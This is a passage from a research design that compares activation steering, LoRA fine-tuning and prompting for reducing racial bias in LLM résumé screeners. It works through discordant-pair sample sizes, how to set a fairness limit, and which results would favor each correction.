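With 5% discordant pairs and a true gap of zero, about 4,300 pairs give an 80% chance of passing. A typical result might be 105 pairs in one direction and 110 in the other, with an interval from −0.7 to +0.4 points. If the correction also reduced discordant pairs to 2%, about 1,700 pairs would be enough. If discordant pairs stayed at 5% and the true gap were half a point, still within the limit, the test would need about 12,400 pairs.

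Setting the limit requires a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from statistics. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-4-31B would both pass with a limit of 1 point, even though Gao and colleagues found statistically significant gaps of 0.61 and 0.67 points in favor of Black applicants. The limit should also depend on the yes-rate. A 1-point gap hardly matters if the screener accepts 80% of applicants, but if it accepts 5%, the same gap changes an applicant's chances by about a fifth.

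To compare two corrections, researchers have to test the difference between them directly, on the same pairs. A gap that is significant after fine-tuning but not after steering doesn't show that steering is better, because the two gaps could be 0.8 and 0.6 points. Suppose steering leaves 3% of pairs discordant and fine-tuning leaves 2%, with no pair discordant under both. The methods then disagree on 5% of pairs and differ by 1 point, so the earlier formula applies, and detecting the difference again takes about 3,900 pairs.

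### What result would favor each method

The most important comparison is how many discordant pairs each version produces in the test where employer, occupation and signal are all new, with every version at the same yes-rate. The researchers should name this as the main outcome before they start, because with nine versions, four settings and several measures, some comparison will favor each method by chance.

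Steering would be the better method if, in that test, it left fewer discordant pairs than LoRA, kept the gap within the limit, recognized qualifications at least as well as LoRA, and clearly outperformed the random directions. The case for steering would be stronger if steering built from bare prompts worked as well as steering built from realistic ones, because a developer could then correct a model without first finding the prompts that make it biased.

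The test would favor fine-tuning if LoRA did better on the new occupations and signals, especially with only 500 matched résumés. If LoRA did better on familiar employers but worse on new ones, that would confirm the usual worry that fine-tuning generalizes poorly, though an employer with a single stable use might still prefer it.

The trained steering edit would help explain either result. If it performed like LoRA and both beat averaged steering, the advantage would come from training on outcomes, and developers could choose between editing activations and editing weights based on cost and access. If both kinds of steering beat LoRA on new employers, that would be the first good evidence in hiring that edits to activations carry over better than edits to weights, whether or not the steering is trained.

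Using both methods would be worthwhile only if the combination left clearly fewer discordant pairs than the better method alone. That could happen if steering removed most of the effect of race and fine-tuning reduced whatever effect lay outside the chosen steering directions.

Possibly, neither method will win. Prompting's strong record in the broader comparisons suggests that a newer model might follow a well-chosen instruction even in realistic prompts. If so, the employer should use the instruction, remove the names, and keep auditing.
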